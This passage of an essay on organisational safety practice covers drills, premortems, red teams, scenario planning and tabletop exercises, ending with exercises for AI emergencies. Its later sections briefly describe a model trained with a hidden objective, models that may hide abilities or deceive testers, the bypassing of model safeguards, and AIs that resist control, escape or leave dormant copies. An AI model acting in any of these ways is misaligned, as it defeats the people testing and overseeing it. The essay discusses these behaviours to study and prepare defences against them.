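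Most simulations also have no penalty for stopping. Thiokol's engineers knew how to recommend a delay, and rehearsing the procedure again wouldn't have made their managers stand by the recommendation. A more useful drill would include those managers, a customer who objects, and a penalty that somebody has to accept. It might still fail to prepare them, because everyone would know that the customer was acting.

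Practice also makes the practised response come to mind first, which does harm when a situation only looks familiar. Cook and colleagues found a few studies in which trainees did worse than people without simulator training, and two of these had trained people for one operation and tested them on another. Threat rigidity theory would predict the same harm in an emergency.

An AI company can drill the known steps of a response, such as halting a run, cancelling stolen passwords, reaching the person in charge at night and warning an outside victim. Arriaga's trial supports putting those steps on a checklist, and the clinic trial supports practising them by hand as well. Deciding whether a model's strange behaviour justifies a halt takes judgement, with no set response to rehearse, and companies more often prepare for it with tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an invented crisis.

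## Red teams, premortems and organised dissent

In a drill, people rehearse their response to a problem that somebody has already thought of. To find other problems, organisations assign people to criticise their plans. A devil's advocate argues against a proposal regardless of what they believe. In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed and writes down why. A red team attacks a system or plan to find its weaknesses. These methods can prevent accidents only if somebody acts on the findings.

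### Sincere doubters and assigned ones

Janis recommended devil's advocates as a remedy for groupthink, and experiments partly support him. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that when Charles Schwenk pooled the research in 1990, people who had heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who had not. But the comparison group had often received an expert's recommendation and heard no objections to it, so almost any criticism might have helped them. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, by Valacich and Schwenk, also describes this baseline.

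Criticism also takes time. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* used a complex planning task with 25 groups to compare devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also argue for a rival plan. The groups with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan, which is a reason to appoint the critic well before a deadline.

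Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that acted dissent could replace sincere dissent. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned argument, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real opinion nobody knew. People who faced the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than people who faced any of the devil's advocates. In an earlier experiment, a devil's advocate had mainly prompted people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

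Nemeth's explanation is that you can't really argue with someone who is only pretending to disagree (*Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Behavioral Scientist). She adds that a sincere challenge helps even when the challenger is wrong, because it frees others to disagree. According to *How to make the best decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), people want the stimulation of dissent without the conflict and dislike it brings.

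In the studies that De Dreu and Weingart pooled, teams that disagreed more about their work tended to perform worse, though performing badly may also lead teams to argue more. De Dreu and Weingart also cite an experiment in which teams made better decisions when members had disagreed before the discussion began. An organisation should therefore try to bring together people who already hold different views, not just encourage more arguing.

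An organisation can look for people who sincerely doubt a plan, even though it can't order anyone to doubt it. If one employee in ten has private doubts, a randomly chosen panel of five has only a 41% chance of including one of them. Asking everybody in writing before the meeting should find more. Nemeth's evidence suggests that the written dissent OpenAI now requires for large training runs would work best if the writer really doubted the run and would have objected unprompted.

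### How a premortem works

Gary Klein, who had studied the fire commanders, designed the premortem to get people to voice doubts they would normally keep to themselves. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the steps. Once the team knows the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every possible reason, especially the impolitic ones. The project manager then reads out one reason, each of the others adds a different one, and they go round until every reason has been shared. Afterwards the manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

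In one session, a team was preparing software for military planners of air campaigns. A man who had said nothing during the long opening meeting wrote that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had already built a fast shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team used the shortcut, and the project succeeded. Klein gives this example of his own method, and he doesn't say how often a session finds nothing useful.

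The contractors at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina have added rules to the premortem, according to EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*. Nobody may talk during the writing, which can last 20 minutes. They invite a "wild card" from outside the project to challenge the team's assumptions. They hold the session early because naming a risk later can sound like blaming a colleague.

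### Where the 30% comes from

Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", citing 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. But the researchers counted the reasons people gave without assessing their quality. As Collins points out in *The premortem*, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The extra reasons may not have been correct.

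The claim has spread anyway. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, cites Klein's article as the source for an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem with 178 students who assessed a university's plan for a swine flu lockdown. It lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or listing only cons, did. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Neither change shows that the students judged the plan more accurately. Lower confidence is an improvement only if they had been overconfident, and the later rise could mean that untested solutions reassured them.

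### Long lists and unchanged plans

In the most encouraging trial, which did measure quality, David Gallop and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to small teams. Half the teams were trained in ordinary brainstorming and half in premortems, and all had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Senior academics who didn't take part in the sessions then scored the results. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, proposed more effective changes, and more often identified the unexpected problems that had occurred in the real case. *How to Catch a Black Swan* reports that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests. With four to six people in each team, there were at most 25 teams, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

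Some other comparisons are less favourable. In *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), a premortem reduced students' confidence in a plan for changing passwords, but doing it in a group had no more effect than doing it alone. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four larger studies, in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved word puzzles. Those who did a premortem became less confident, but they also blamed their imagined failure more on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. These were individuals with private goals, so a team with a project manager might behave differently.

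Teams working on real projects don't always change their plans after a premortem. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams, which listed on average about 18 reasons why their game might fail and 17 remedies. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet few teams simplified their designs. There is some evidence that premortems improve performance. In a study of 52 army cadets who planned field exercises under time pressure, teams committed fewer fouls after a premortem than after the standard military method, without taking longer.

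At Savannah River, 39 premortems produced 1,232 risks, an average of 32 each. Of the 425 risks that later appeared in project risk registers, premortems had identified 74%, and subsequent reviews found the rest. Premortems had the advantage of coming first, when they could collect all the obvious risks. The two methods found similar proportions of serious risks. EFCOG doesn't report how many of the risks happened, or how many accidents the teams failed to foresee. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) used a better test for two other methods at a clinic for patients on blood thinners, comparing the predicted risks with those identified by looking back.

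People can learn to identify more harms without identifying more serious ones. *Farsight* (2024) tested a tool that prompts people building AI applications to think about possible harms. After using it, they could name two or three more harms on their own, but the average likelihood and severity of the harms they named didn't change.

Organisations can also fear the list of possible failures that a premortem produces. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, recommend the method for US defence strategy, but warn that opponents of a plan could use the results against it or leak them to the press. They therefore held their own sessions "quietly in a trusted group and without a written record". This probably made participants more candid, but without a record nobody can check later whether officials heeded the warnings.

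### A war game restarted

Miller learned about premortems from Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general better known for winning a war game that the Pentagon then restarted. The game, Millennium Challenge 2002, cost $250 million and tested new ideas about warfare by setting American forces against an unnamed enemy, which Van Riper commanded. He sent sensitive orders by courier and signalled to aircraft with lanterns, which left less radio traffic to intercept. He attacked before the American forces did, aiming at a fleet of 16 ships, according to OODA Loop. The simulated battle destroyed the carrier group in about ten minutes.

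The Spokesman-Review reports that an adjudicator ruled the attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war and refloated all but four of the ships. The organisers later ordered Van Riper's side to switch on its anti-aircraft radars so that the Americans could destroy them, and not to shoot at approaching troop aircraft. The command that ran the exercise conceded in its report that these limits had scripted the outcome and assured an American victory.

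One reason to restart the simulation was that thousands of troops were waiting to take part in linked live exercises and would have learned little if it had ended at once. The adjudicator may also have been right that the attack was unrealistic. But the victory was scripted, so it isn't evidence for the ideas the exercise was supposed to test.

The organisers had also defined success so broadly that the exercise could hardly fail. The National Security Archive's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002), Van Riper's own report, quotes the official definition of success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, which covers every result except abandoning it.

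The exercise's influence is hard to judge. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, think the command's credibility never recovered; Anderson had been on the red team. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, describes a dispute that began when the red team learned that the results were scripted. Van Riper later asked the command to explain publicly how the exercise had influenced its thinking. In 2008 a new commander, James Mattis, dropped the approach to warfare that Van Riper had criticised, but by then the military also had years of experience in Iraq to learn from.

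Few people could judge the dispute, because Van Riper's report was secret. The Pentagon took eleven years to answer a request for it and then released only part of it, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged war game exposed US vulnerability low tech warfare* (2024).

### Airport screeners and mock attackers

Covert tests of airport security are more realistic, because the screeners don't know they are being tested. In 2015 the press reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock weapons and explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The government reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration, and the agency retrained its screeners. Two years later ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80% in new tests. The testers know the system well and look for its weak points, so these figures don't show that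 screeners miss most weapons. Outsiders also can't tell whether the second set of tests was as hard as the first.

The TSA could be slow to fix weaknesses it already knew about. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed nine weaknesses that covert testers had referred to the TSA's central process for fixing them. By September 2018 that process had formally resolved none of the nine. In some cases, officials had taken up to seven months to decide which office was responsible.

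Mock attacks on American nuclear power plants had more lasting consequences. In the 1990s the attackers exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half the plants they tested. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission cancelled the programme in 1998, then restored it after the decision became public. Since 2005 the law has required such an exercise at each plant at least every three years. This helps protect the exercises from being cancelled by a manager or regulator who would rather not know the results, but it doesn't guarantee a fair test. In 2004 the industry hired Wackenhut, a security company that guarded nearly half of the plants, to supply the attackers.

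Defenders can also cheat in these exercises. In June 2003, guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, did suspiciously well in an exercise. The Energy Department's inspector general found that two of them had seen computer simulations of the attacks beforehand. In July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached the building that stores its enriched uranium.

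### When a red team finds nothing

A red team that finds nothing provides only weak reassurance, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of containing a particular serious flaw, and the red team would catch it half the time. Among 100 such systems, 20 would have the flaw and the team would catch it in ten. Of the 90 systems that passed, ten would still have it. A clean result lowers the risk from 20% to about 11%.

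If the guards know the plan and the attackers find only one flaw in ten, a clean result lowers the risk only to 18%. If they find 90% of flaws, it lowers the risk to about 2%. Adding a second team with an independent 50% chance of finding the flaw would lower the original 11% to 6%, so hiring people with different methods may help more than giving the same people another week.

An organisation can estimate how often its red teams catch flaws by planting one and seeing which teams find it. Anthropic published a test of this kind in March 2025. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. Three teams could examine the model's inner workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it. Four teams are too few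 to give a reliable rate, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one, but the result suggests that access to a model's inner workings and training data matters a great deal.

The calculation also assumes that the system doesn't conceal the flaw during testing. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that open-ended testing can't fully reveal the risks of an AI system that may conceal its abilities or deceive people strategically. If a model behaved perfectly whenever it was tested, a clean result would leave the risk at 20%. The paper recommends supplementing testing with structured stories, written by people and AI models, about what could go wrong, much as in a premortem, but acknowledges that institutions have hardly begun to do this.

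### Who tests AI models, and who can act

AI companies have their own staff, hired specialists, independent groups such as METR, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute attack their models before release. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024), Michael Feffer and colleagues found little agreement about the purpose of red teaming, who should do it, what resources they should have, or what should happen to the results. They considered red teaming valuable, but thought that presenting it as the answer to every risk came close to security theatre.

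Some of the testing since then has clearly been useful. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that its experts had bypassed the safeguards of every system they had tested. But for two models released six months apart, the time they needed rose from about ten minutes for the earlier model to more than seven hours for the later one. Developers can evidently strengthen safeguards when somebody keeps testing them. Bad results can also stop a release, as they did with GPT-6.1, though those results came from OpenAI's own tests.

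Outside testers still depend on the company for access and often have little time, as METR did with o3. They may also have to accept limits on what they publish. In August 2025 METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5, because OpenAI had given METR sensitive information. Testers may have to choose between learning more and being free to publish what they learn. Readers of an approved report can't tell what the company would have blocked.

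*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for outsiders who test in good faith, and a way to alert every company whose models may share a flaw. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues went further and proposed four levels of outside auditing, from a limited check of a system to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. But better access alone wouldn't give testers the power to delay a launch.

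That power may matter more than finding further flaws. If a red team finds half of a model's serious flaws and the company fixes 40% of those, 80% of the flaws remain. If the team found every flaw and the company still fixed only 40%, 60% would remain, whereas fixing everything the existing team finds would leave 50%. Before testing starts, a company and its testers could agree who must respond to each serious finding, by what date, and who may release the model while a finding is still open. The TSA's experience with its nine weaknesses suggests that naming the responsible person can take months if it is left until after the test.

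## Scenario planning and tabletop exercises

In scenario planning, an organisation works out several different futures and tests its plans against each. This looks further ahead than red teaming, which attacks systems and plans that already exist. Like tabletop exercises, scenario planning lets people do difficult thinking before they are under acute pressure.

American and French government agencies began using scenario planning in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell adopted it in the late 1960s. It became popular after Shell coped well with the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of large American companies, said they used it (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*). MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes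 a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. Its managers had imagined futures in which they couldn't depend on Enron, so they reduced that dependence before Enron collapsed in 2001, and the credit union survived. But such stories may overstate how well scenario planning works, because people rarely collect cases in which a company planned for several futures and then faced a different one.

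### Building a set of scenarios

Scenario planners start with a decision and a period of time, and list whatever could affect the outcome. They set aside anything that is nearly certain and choose the two uncertainties that matter most. Giving each uncertainty two possible outcomes produces four futures. Ten uncertainties would produce 1,024, so planners leave most uncertainties out to keep the job manageable. They write a story for each of the four futures, check how every plan would do in each one, and note early signs that would show which future is arriving.

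Suppose a rocket company has to decide what launch date to promise its customers. It doesn't know whether its heat shield will pass a test or need a redesign, or whether a rival will be ready to fly this year. It can promise a fixed date, or charge less for a contract that lets it postpone. The table shows invented profits in millions of dollars.

| Future | Fixed date | Right to postpone |
|---|---|---|
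| Shield passes, rival late | 100 | 85 |
| Shield passes, rival ready | 80 | 60 |
| Shield needs redesign, rival late | −20 | 50 |
| Shield needs redesign, rival ready | −80 | 10 |

If the rival is equally likely to be late or ready, the fixed date earns more on average only if the chance of a redesign is below about 18%. The company can't work out that chance from the scenarios, but its managers now know to ask their engineers about it. The bottom row also shows where acute pressure would come from. With a fixed date, a faulty shield and a rival ready to launch, managers would have strong reasons to persuade themselves that the old shield was safe enough. Signing the other contract a year earlier would remove much of that pressure.

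### Experiments with students

Most people are too sure of their forecasts. If someone is 90% confident that next year's profit margin will be between 4% and 6%, the true figure will often fall outside that range. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested whether scenarios widen such ranges. His business students gave wider ranges after using scenarios, but he had no control group, so answering the same questions twice may have contributed to the change.

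Schoemaker suggested that scenarios use one bias to offset another. People tend to find a detailed story more likely than a plain statement, even though every added detail makes the story less likely. Detailed scenarios therefore make unusual futures feel more possible, which counters overconfidence. The method can also backfire. *Scenario Planning*, his later guide for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports in a note that people who had to give reasons for extreme outcomes sometimes narrowed their estimated ranges because they didn't believe their own reasons.

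Three years later, in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek had 186 students read one scenario, two scenarios or none, then make forecasts for the next fifty years. Those who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts, even if they had read two that conflicted. This seems to point the other way from Schoemaker's result, but the two may be compatible, because he measured the width of people's ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek measured how confident people said they were. Someone can accept that more outcomes are possible and still feel surer of their best guess, perhaps because they have now thought about it.

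Scenarios may also weaken framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded as a gain or as a loss. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) found this effect in an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but quality was measured by the students' ratings of their own decisions.

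Whether scenarios help seems to depend on the task. *Overcoming strategic persistence* reports that in a business simulation where players had to change strategy to succeed, those who had imagined different futures found it easier to switch. But *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* describes an experiment in which scenarios could make demand forecasts, and decisions about how much to produce, worse. A vivid story may distract people from a product's past sales, which are good evidence about next month's demand, whereas an AI developer facing a new kind of model has less past evidence to overlook.

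### Experts choosing roads and ports

Phadnis and colleagues tested experienced people on real decisions. Three American transport agencies invited executives, planners and other experts to one-day workshops about investments such as roads, railways and ports. Before each workshop, the researchers randomly assigned each expert to one scenario about the next 30 years. Experts with the same scenario discussed it together in the morning, and the groups compared conclusions in the afternoon.

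At one ocean port, the experts changed about 70% of their judgements during this process, but their average confidence rose only from 81.1% to 81.4%. At a federal agency, the share of recommendations for the least flexible option, which committed money to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%. This is encouraging because flexible commitments make it cheaper to stop or change course later. However, the questionnaire pointed out which options were flexible, which may have prompted some of the change. There was also no control group, and the 351 pairs of recommendations came from only 27 people, so the result is less certain than the researchers' statistical tests suggest.

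The morning results are more troubling. When experts changed their minds about an investment, they became more favourable 63% of the time if it was useful in their assigned scenario, and less favourable 69% of the time if it was wasteful in that scenario. But they were asked whether the agency should make the investment at all, and being randomly assigned a scenario is no evidence that it will happen. Some of the changes may have come from good arguments raised in the discussion that apply in any future. Still, whoever writes the only scenario a board reads can probably influence its decision, so a board should always see several.

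### When the chances add up to 158%

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a more serious problem when he asked political experts to imagine different futures for Canada. Their probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should, but the average expert's total was 158% afterwards, according to Econlib (2006). The experts also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. The invented figures below show how one expert could reach that total of 158%.

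| Future | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together, unchanged | 50% | 50% |
| Canada stays together, with stronger provinces | 25% | 38% |
| Quebec leaves, the rest stays together | 15% | 35% |
| Quebec leaves, the rest breaks up | 10% | 35% |
| Total | 100% | 158% |

The expert considers one story at a time. When picturing how Quebec might leave, the expert thinks of referendums and angry speeches, and 35% seems reasonable. The expert doesn't have to take the extra 20 points from another row. *Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, explains this by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events. A more detailed description brings more supporting reasons to mind, so people usually give the parts of an event a higher total probability than the whole.

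Dividing every figure by 1.58 corrects the total but doesn't remove the bias. The estimated chance that Quebec leaves was 25% before the exercise and would still be 44% after this correction. The same bias can distort a safety review. If a team describes one danger in five separate stories and another in a single line, the first will probably seem larger than it is.

Open-minded specialists were the experts most affected, presumably because they could invent the most convincing paths. People with one big theory dismissed the odd futures and so made fewer of these errors. *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, by Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, describes conditions under which people's probabilities add up to less than 100% rather than more.

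Training seems able to prevent much of the harm. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training before they spent months forecasting world events. The scenario training took about 45 minutes and warned people against giving the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. People who received it forecast more accurately than people with no training. Probability training, which taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, improved accuracy even more. The questions stayed open for about three months on average, so the result may not hold for the longer periods that scenario planners usually consider.

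Organisations can also correct probability estimates after people have made them. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* reports that making each analyst's probabilities internally consistent, then averaging across analysts, cut the average error by 61%. It would therefore make sense to use scenarios to identify what might happen, and to estimate the probabilities separately.

### How a tabletop exercise works

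Players in a tabletop exercise first learn their roles and powers. The organisers then give them a series of "injects", which are new pieces of information such as an alert, an email from a worried customer or a news report, and the players decide what to do. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, explain that injects can fit an incident lasting weeks into a few hours. They found that a discussion exercise loses its value without a facilitator, because nobody brings out disagreements or stops the group from agreeing too soon. Their lessons come from 25 exercises with 743 trainees, mostly students. They also cite six ransomware exercises for 90 decision-makers, who found them valuable but too short.

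In 2017, Elena Skryabina and colleagues reviewed the research on health emergency exercises. Participants generally felt more knowledgeable and confident afterwards, and the exercises exposed gaps in plans. But much of the evidence was self-reported, and few studies could show that an organisation did better in a real emergency.

*Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) examines what predicts success within an exercise, using emails and computer logs from 76 learners, mostly students, in 23 teams. For each task, it compares the kind of thinking required, on a scale from remembering facts to creating something new, with the kind shown in the team's emails. For example, there is a mismatch if a team replies "thanks for the information" when it should be deciding whether to warn the authorities. Each step of mismatch lowered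 the odds of completing a task by 35%, so a team with an 80% chance of success would drop to 72% with one step.

Apart from general differences between teams, the model explained only 4% of the variation. A computer model that used the text of the emails and logs predicted success much better. Given one completed task and one missed task, it would give the completed one the higher chance of success about 80% of the time. Organisers could use such a model to spot struggling teams early. But success meant completing tasks in the exercise, so the study doesn't show which teams would handle a real attack well.

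### Three rehearsals that came true

Sometimes the rehearsed disaster happens, and an official inquiry then examines what people did with the warning.

| Exercise | What it found | What officials did about it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Pam, Louisiana, July 2004 | A slow hurricane could flood New Orleans and kill some 60,000 people | Drafted plans for rescue and medical care, but left transport unfinished | Hurricane Katrina, 13 months later |
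| Exercise Cygnus, Britain, October 2016 | The country could not cope with a severe flu pandemic | Had completed 8 of 22 recommendations by June 2020 | Covid-19, just over three years later |
| Crimson Contagion, United States, January–August 2019 | It was unclear who would lead, and masks and other supplies would run short | Ordered work on better flu vaccines, but left most gaps open | Covid-19, about five months later |

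Congressional inquiries after Katrina found that officials had used some of the plans from Pam, such as the one for temporary medical sites. The worst gap was transport for people without cars. According to a Senate committee's report, Louisiana's transport department had accepted responsibility for this in 2005 but had made no arrangements by the time the storm came. Lack of money had also delayed follow-up workshops. Evacuation by car went much better than planners had assumed in Pam, and over a million people left. Officials seem to have learned something from an earlier real evacuation that they hadn't learned from the exercise. Drivers had sat in jams for hours while leaving for Hurricane Ivan in September 2004, and the state improved its traffic plan afterwards.

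Cygnus prompted officials to draft emergency legislation that became the basis for Britain's Coronavirus Act in March 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported in 2024 that much of the other follow-up work had stopped because the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. But completing all 22 recommendations wouldn't have been enough. The inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Cygnus began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, when the disease was already widespread, so the players never had to decide whether to try to stop it. Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise about a coronavirus, had raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing eight months earlier, but officials did little about them.

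Crimson Contagion is the weakest evidence of neglect because five months is too short to build mask factories, although a government can settle who is in charge in that time. In March 2020 the White House moved leadership of the response from the health department to FEMA, the federal emergency agency, while states competed with one another for supplies. In a 2022 report, a Senate committee blamed both years of underinvestment and early mistakes in the response.

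People remember these three exercises because the disasters they rehearsed later happened, which is unusual. None had a comparison group, so nobody can say how much worse the response would have been without the exercise. The inquiries can still show whether officials fixed a weakness they already knew about.

The Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017 shows why participants' opinions are poor evidence of whether exercises fix an organisation's problems. In an exercise a year earlier, the police officer responsible for coordinating the emergency services had been overwhelmed. The public inquiry found that the police had not corrected the problem and that it happened again on the night. Fire crews took more than two hours to reach the arena. Yet when Skryabina's team studied health staff who had responded to the attack, those who had taken part in earlier exercises felt better prepared. They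 may well have been, since an exercise can improve a nurse's skills without changing how the police organise a control room.

### Plans that only reassure

The sociologist Lee Clarke argued in *Mission Improbable* (1999) that some emergency plans are "fantasy documents". Organisations write them to convince the public, and often themselves, that a danger is under control, although nobody has enough experience to know whether the plan would work. Planners often treat an unfamiliar disaster as a larger version of a familiar one, as American officials did when they planned to evacuate cities before a nuclear war.

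One of Clarke's main examples is the oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska in 1989. In its response plan, the industry had promised to get equipment to a spill within about five hours. It took more than twelve, because the barge meant to carry it was out of service and unloaded. Two decades later, BP's plan for spills in the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses among the animals to protect, though none live there, and named an expert who had died years before. Regulators had approved the plan before the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

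Clarke's idea of a fantasy plan is more useful before a plan fails than after. Both of these plans contained claims that anyone could have checked in an afternoon. An inspector could have asked to see the barge or telephoned the expert. Exercises can also become rituals that reassure people without making them safer, if an organisation counts how many it has held but not how many of the resulting repairs are overdue.

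An AI company's plan for a model that escapes is at particular risk of becoming a fantasy document, because nobody has much experience with escapes. The company may treat the model as an ordinary hacker, as OpenAI's staff did in July 2026.

### Exercises for AI emergencies

Some AI exercises have involved people who would handle a real incident. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held a four-hour tabletop exercise with more than 50 people from government and industry. A second followed in September, and in January 2025 the agency published a playbook for sharing information about attacks on AI systems. Both exercises concerned cybersecurity incidents, not a model that had escaped its developer's control. AI companies have published little about whether their executives rehearse the decision to halt a training run.

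Other games explore races between companies and countries. In *Intelligence Rising*, players lead AI companies or governments and decide what to develop, how much to spend on safety and whether to cooperate. The organisers' 2024 account of 43 games describes races as destabilising and cooperation as crucial for avoiding catastrophe. The organisers wrote the rules, so the outcomes partly reflect their beliefs about AI. The games are better evidence of how players argue and bargain than of how likely a race is to end badly.

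The research organisation RAND has run an exercise in which players acted as senior US security officials after a deadly cyberattack. The players struggled to choose a response without knowing whether a foreign state, a terrorist group or an AI acting alone was behind it. RAND has also published frameworks, which are written plans rather than rehearsals, for emergencies in which people lose control of an AI system. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, notes that one RAND analysis covers measures as drastic as shutting down the internet.

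Gruetzemacher, who helped run *Intelligence Rising*, proposes a framework with automatic cut-offs for accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, and step-by-step escalation against an AI that deliberately resists control. He warns that such an AI might leave dormant copies that would restart once people lifted the emergency measures. An exercise based on this idea would therefore have to continue past the shutdown, until the players decide whether it is safe to switch the systems back on. OpenAI had to make smaller decisions of this kind after each of its pauses in 2026.

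Organisers need a way to find scenarios that nobody in the room would think of. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) recommends a method from aviation and other dangerous industries. Analysts list every important command in a system and consider four ways each could cause harm: nobody gives it, somebody gives it when it is harmful, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or not long enough. For an order to halt a training run, the four situations are a halt that never comes, a needless halt, a halt that comes hours late and a restart that comes too soon. Twenty-five commands would yield 100 situations to consider. In a trial at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose early repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate relies on hindsight, and a list of situations doesn't show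 which are likely.

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes exercises about a theft from a company's internal AI agent, sabotage of its training systems and a sudden jump in ability at several companies at once. Organisers would measure how quickly people assessed the problem, how long the intruder remained, how many protective measures people adopted and how well they informed others. These are better measures than participants' confidence. Nobody has yet run the exercises. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible security projects, and plans for responding to incidents came third for cost-effectiveness. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services, and the ranking doesn't test whether such plans work.

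Mehta also suggests comparing teams that follow the proposed system with teams that respond as they do now, which would provide the control group that Pam, Cygnus and Crimson Contagion lacked. To have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference (half a standard deviation), organisers would need about 64 teams in each group. There are far fewer frontier AI developers than that, so each would have to supply many teams.
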